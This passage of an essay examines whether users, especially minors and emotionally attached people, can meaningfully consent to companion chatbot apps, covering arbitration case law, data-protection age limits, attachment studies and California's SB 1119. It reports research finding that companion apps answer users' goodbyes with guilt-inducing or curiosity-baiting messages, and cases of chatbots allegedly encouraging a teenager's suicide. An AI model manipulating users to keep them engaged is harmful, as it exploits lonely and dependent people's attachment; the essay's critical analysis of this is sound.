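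Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is vivid, and people have reason to take each decision seriously. A sign-up screen meets none of these conditions, unlike Carol's decision to give her sister a kidney. They call consent "unwitting" when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and "coerced" when refusing would mean losing too much. Consent to chatbot terms can often be called unwitting. Whether it is also coerced depends on the user. The man with the deposit could have written his own letter, but someone who has confided in the same character for a year may find it hard to refuse a new policy.

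Phillips goes further and argues that companion AI amounts to experimenting on people without their consent. This seems too strong as a description of every companion app, since offering a risky product isn't the same as running a study. The argument is more persuasive where a company trains its models on intimate conversations and users cannot withdraw.

I think most critics of consent would admit that the best argument for it is that people want different things. One Character.AI user would be horrified to learn that a stranger had bought her chats. Another has talked to the same character for two years and would be heartbroken to lose it. Neither a ban on transferring chats to a buyer nor an unconditional sale would suit both users, and a judge or ombudsman couldn't tell which user wants what without asking them.

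That supports asking users at the right moment, but it does little to justify relying on the click at sign-up. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, proposes that users should at least have to opt in before a company's buyer receives their data. Such a request would nearly meet Richards and Hartzog's conditions, because companies are rarely sold and users can easily picture a stranger owning their conversations. Many people would never reply, particularly those who stopped using the app long ago, so the law would still have to choose a default for them. For conversations with a "therapist", deletion seems the safer default.

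## Can children and emotionally dependent users consent to companion apps?

The woman who told a character about her depression was an adult, so the law presumed she could decide for herself. But many Character.AI accounts were registered to minors. A child can press the same button as an adult, yet informed consent also requires competence and the freedom to refuse. Children may lack the competence, and users of any age who have become attached to a companion chatbot may not be free to refuse.

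### Contracts that a child can cancel

American contract law has long let minors cancel contracts because of their age, a right called disaffirmance. In California, a minor can make most contracts that an adult can, and can disaffirm them through any act or statement that shows the intention. A child harmed by a chatbot should therefore be able to cancel the terms of service and sue, but the terms often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Disaffirmance often fails to remove that clause.

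The US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) dealt with this in *Garcia v. Roblox*, a case about data collection by a gaming platform. A girl known as R.G. had used Roblox since she was nine or ten. In May 2023, her parents helped her set up an account on a page that said clicking "Sign Up" meant agreeing to the terms, "including the arbitration clause". The family sued in April 2025. The court accepted that suing was enough to show R.G. wanted to disaffirm, but in February 2026 it sent her claims to arbitration anyway. Her parents had accepted the clause and supervised her use of Roblox, so the court thought it fair to bind her through them. She had also kept using Roblox until September 2025, and in the court's view a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while cancelling its obligations.

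The court's reasoning about R.G.'s parents makes the child's own understanding irrelevant. Her lawyers had argued that presenting legal terms to a child through dense links was oppressive, but the court said this didn't matter because it had bound her through two adults. *A.A. v. Roku*, decided in May 2026, likewise bound children to terms a parent had clicked to accept. Children's medicine also relies on parents' permission, but a doctor first explains the treatment to the parent, whereas R.G.'s parents may never have opened the terms.

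The reasoning about continued use would be harsher still on users of companion apps. To disaffirm effectively, a child would have to stop talking to the companion, and a child who has become dependent on it is the least likely to manage that. (R.G. may still ask to add claims about her use of Roblox after September 2025.)

An arbitrator, rather than a court, may decide whether a child has disaffirmed a contract, because many arbitration clauses give the arbitrator the power to rule on the validity of the contract, including the clause itself. In *Williams v. Moon Active* (December 2025), a girl had confirmed in a pop-up that she was over 18 to play Coin Master, a mobile game with a slot-machine feature. Her lawyers later wrote to the company disaffirming "all contracts" with it. According to Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*,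 the judge treated the letter as a challenge to the terms as a whole and left it to the arbitrator. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a California appeal court had refused to send a young player's claims to arbitration, but the *Williams* judge distinguished that case because the player had disaffirmed "any" contract rather than "all contracts". This difference in wording should hardly matter, but for now it may determine whether a child's claims are heard in court.

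Families who sued over Character.AI faced the same kind of clause when Google, another defendant, asked a court to order arbitration under Character.AI's terms. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) quotes the parents' reply that the clause was "buried" in the terms and didn't bind children. The parents still agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable, but complained that the defendants' strategy had left them "no practical choice".

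The best-known of these lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, involved a different Garcia family. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, allegedly with encouragement from a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She argued that Character.AI and Google were negligent, and that they should be liable even without proof of negligence, as makers of dangerous products sometimes are. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. It is unclear whether they finalised the settlement. There was no trial, and the settlement sets no precedent on the legal effect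 of a 14-year-old's acceptance of such terms.

Data-protection law sets its own age limits. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires verifiable parental consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the child is under 13. Article 8 of the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service using their data, and lets each EU country lower it to 13. Article 8 applies only when the company relies on consent as its lawful basis for using the data.

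A 14-year-old girl in California who tells a companion chatbot about trouble at school is too old to be covered by COPPA, and she can accept the terms and later try to disaffirm them. If she lived in an EU country that has kept the limit at 16, a parent would have to authorise her consent to the use of her data. Different ages for different decisions can make sense, since competence depends on the task. But these rules concern data and contracts, and none of them addresses whether a 14-year-old can judge the risk of becoming attached to a chatbot, which is probably the hardest of the three decisions.

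### Is an attached user free to leave?

Attachment alone doesn't make a user's consent involuntary. People in love often make valid decisions, even when those decisions are bad. It matters more whether users could foresee the attachment and whether the company uses it to keep them using the app.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Many of these people probably agreed to something more like entertainment than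 a companion.

People with fewer close relationships were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Those who named it reported lower well-being than other users with similar overall use (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves, although intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey data. Companion use may make people unhappier, or unhappy people may look for companions, and the study can't show which. Even if the second explanation is right, consent is still a problem, because a lonely person with few alternatives has more to lose by refusing.

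Knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't reliably prevent attachment. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. This user already knew that the chatbot wasn't real, so a notice saying "this is AI" would have told them nothing new. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. The study can't show how common such reactions are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, and nobody verified the users' ages.

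Some apps also make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. This matters for voluntariness because it is harder for a company to say it is giving people what they want if they stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

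One guilt-inducing message is a mild form of control that most adults can ignore, but such messages are harder to ignore when they come every night for a year from a character that remembers the user's secrets. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection described a character that seemed upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while.

Attachment also affects whether users freely consent to updates. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and users who had treated their Replika as a partner described the change as a bereavement. After protests, the company restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February. Terms of service usually allow a company to change its product, so these users had probably consented in the contractual sense, but they did so before they had become attached to a companion. When Luka removed the feature, they could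 only keep a companion they no longer recognised or give it up, and Richards and Hartzog would probably call consent under those conditions coerced.

A right to veto every change would go too far because attached users could block safety fixes. Character.AI has banned under-18s from open-ended chat, which many parents must have welcomed. But one user, still a minor, complained on Reddit of losing an app that had helped with their mental health. Neither user nor parent can settle this conflict by clicking a button. Advance warning, time to adjust and a copy of their conversations would at least make it easier for people to refuse a change. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend portable data and support for users who want to leave.

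### Do reminders help?

Laws require reminders on the theory that people who remember a chatbot isn't human will depend on it less. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 243 warns that tactics for drawing lonely people back into a conversation can deepen their dependency. It cites the case of a 17-year-old boy with autism in Texas who became increasingly isolated after forming a strong attachment to a chatbot.

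Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius doubt that reminding users a chatbot isn't human is the right remedy. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on other people's research and doesn't test reminders. Campos-Castillo explains the argument in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. People who feel close to chatbots generally know that they aren't human, so a reminder gives them no new information. It could even backfire, since many people confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement from them, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder may also sadden someone who has nobody else to talk to. Her gravest concern, which is also the most speculative part of the argument, is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to "join" the chatbot in its own reality.

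Banks and Li (2026) ran an experiment that bears indirectly on this question in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They gave 46 adults one of two descriptions of a Replika character called Jackie, then let them chat with it for 15 minutes. They described Jackie to some participants as a program "without any mind or emotion behind it" and to the others as having a deep mind and emotions. People who read the "mindless" description rated Jackie lower on how well it could connect with them, but about the same on whether it could inspire or improve them.

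So a statement about what a chatbot is can influence how people see it, at least at a first meeting. But no participant read a neutral description, so it is unclear which of the two descriptions changed the ratings. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and every participant read their description only once, before meeting Jackie. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a user would respond to seeing the same reminder for the hundredth time.

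Whether reminders are worthwhile also depends on their purpose. There is little evidence for using them to treat dependence, and a plausible argument against it. But they can still inform a person who is confused, like the user who asks her favourite character whether it is human. This is a reason for apps to answer truthfully when someone asks or seems unsure, and timed notices seem a poor substitute for that.

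### Are companion apps an experiment?

Phillips argues that companion AI amounts to experimenting on people without their consent, and Kentucky's attorney general raises a similar objection in a complaint against Character.AI's owner. The comparison with research is appealing because Banks and Li needed a university ethics board's approval and the participant's informed consent before they could let an adult talk to Replika for 15 minutes, while Replika's customers can talk to it for years after accepting its terms.

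Defenders of the apps can reply that research ethics exists because researchers use participants to gain knowledge, while customers use the apps for their own purposes. Adults may choose relationships that other people find strange or unwise, and some of them benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbot use improved people's mood or reduced loneliness in the short term. Even the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill to restrict companion chatbots, acknowledges that they can offer support and comfort. Banks and Li suggest that reminders might harm people who are getting meaningful support.

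This reply seems mostly right for adults, but it doesn't cover everything companies do. A company that tests several goodbye messages to find out which one keeps users longest is running an experiment in the ordinary sense, and the users gain nothing from taking part. The reply also doesn't apply to children, because it depends on the user being competent to choose.

### Restricting the product

If a child can't give informed consent and a parent's click proves little, lawmakers can regulate the chatbot itself. California's first attempt, *AB 1064*, would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because he feared it could end up banning minors from using such products altogether.

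On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes several of them. SB 867 places a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, and AB 1856 revises the state's age-checking rules. The main chatbot law is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, which passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla).

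Most of the statute's duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. It also turns off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or claiming to be human or capable of emotion. Several of these rules target the behaviour that De Freitas and the Reddit users described, and they apply regardless of what the child has agreed to.

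A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law, which could matter a good deal because they haven't agreed to the app's terms of service.

The law also replaces SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours, with a periodic notice in language suitable for a child. It seems that the old rules end on 1 January 2027 and the replacement starts six months later. If so, children in California may have less protection under these laws in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

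A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that most apps will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store. For chatbots used in a web browser, the standard will come from regulations that California's attorney general plans to finalise by the end of 2026. Under the draft, companies may estimate age from a face scan or check an identity document, but may not rely on a user's own statement, so the pop-up that the Coin Master player clicked through would not be enough.

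Age checks also reduce privacy. One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study stopped using a platform that had asked for a face scan, because they feared hackers and losing their anonymity. The law may also lead companies to shut children out, because a company that excludes minors avoids nearly all the other duties, including risk assessments and independent audits. That would protect some children from harm, but it would also take the apps away from teenagers who use them well. One user in the same study had tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with other people, and another had practised telling a crush about their feelings.

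Other states are also moving towards limits on the product. Connecticut's companion-chatbot law will restrict what chatbots may do with minors, and Colorado's will require companies to estimate users' ages. These protections generally end at 18. Unless a company chooses to apply California's rules to everyone, a girl who has used a companion app under those limits for two years can talk to it all night once she turns 18, and nobody has to check whether she has become dependent on it.
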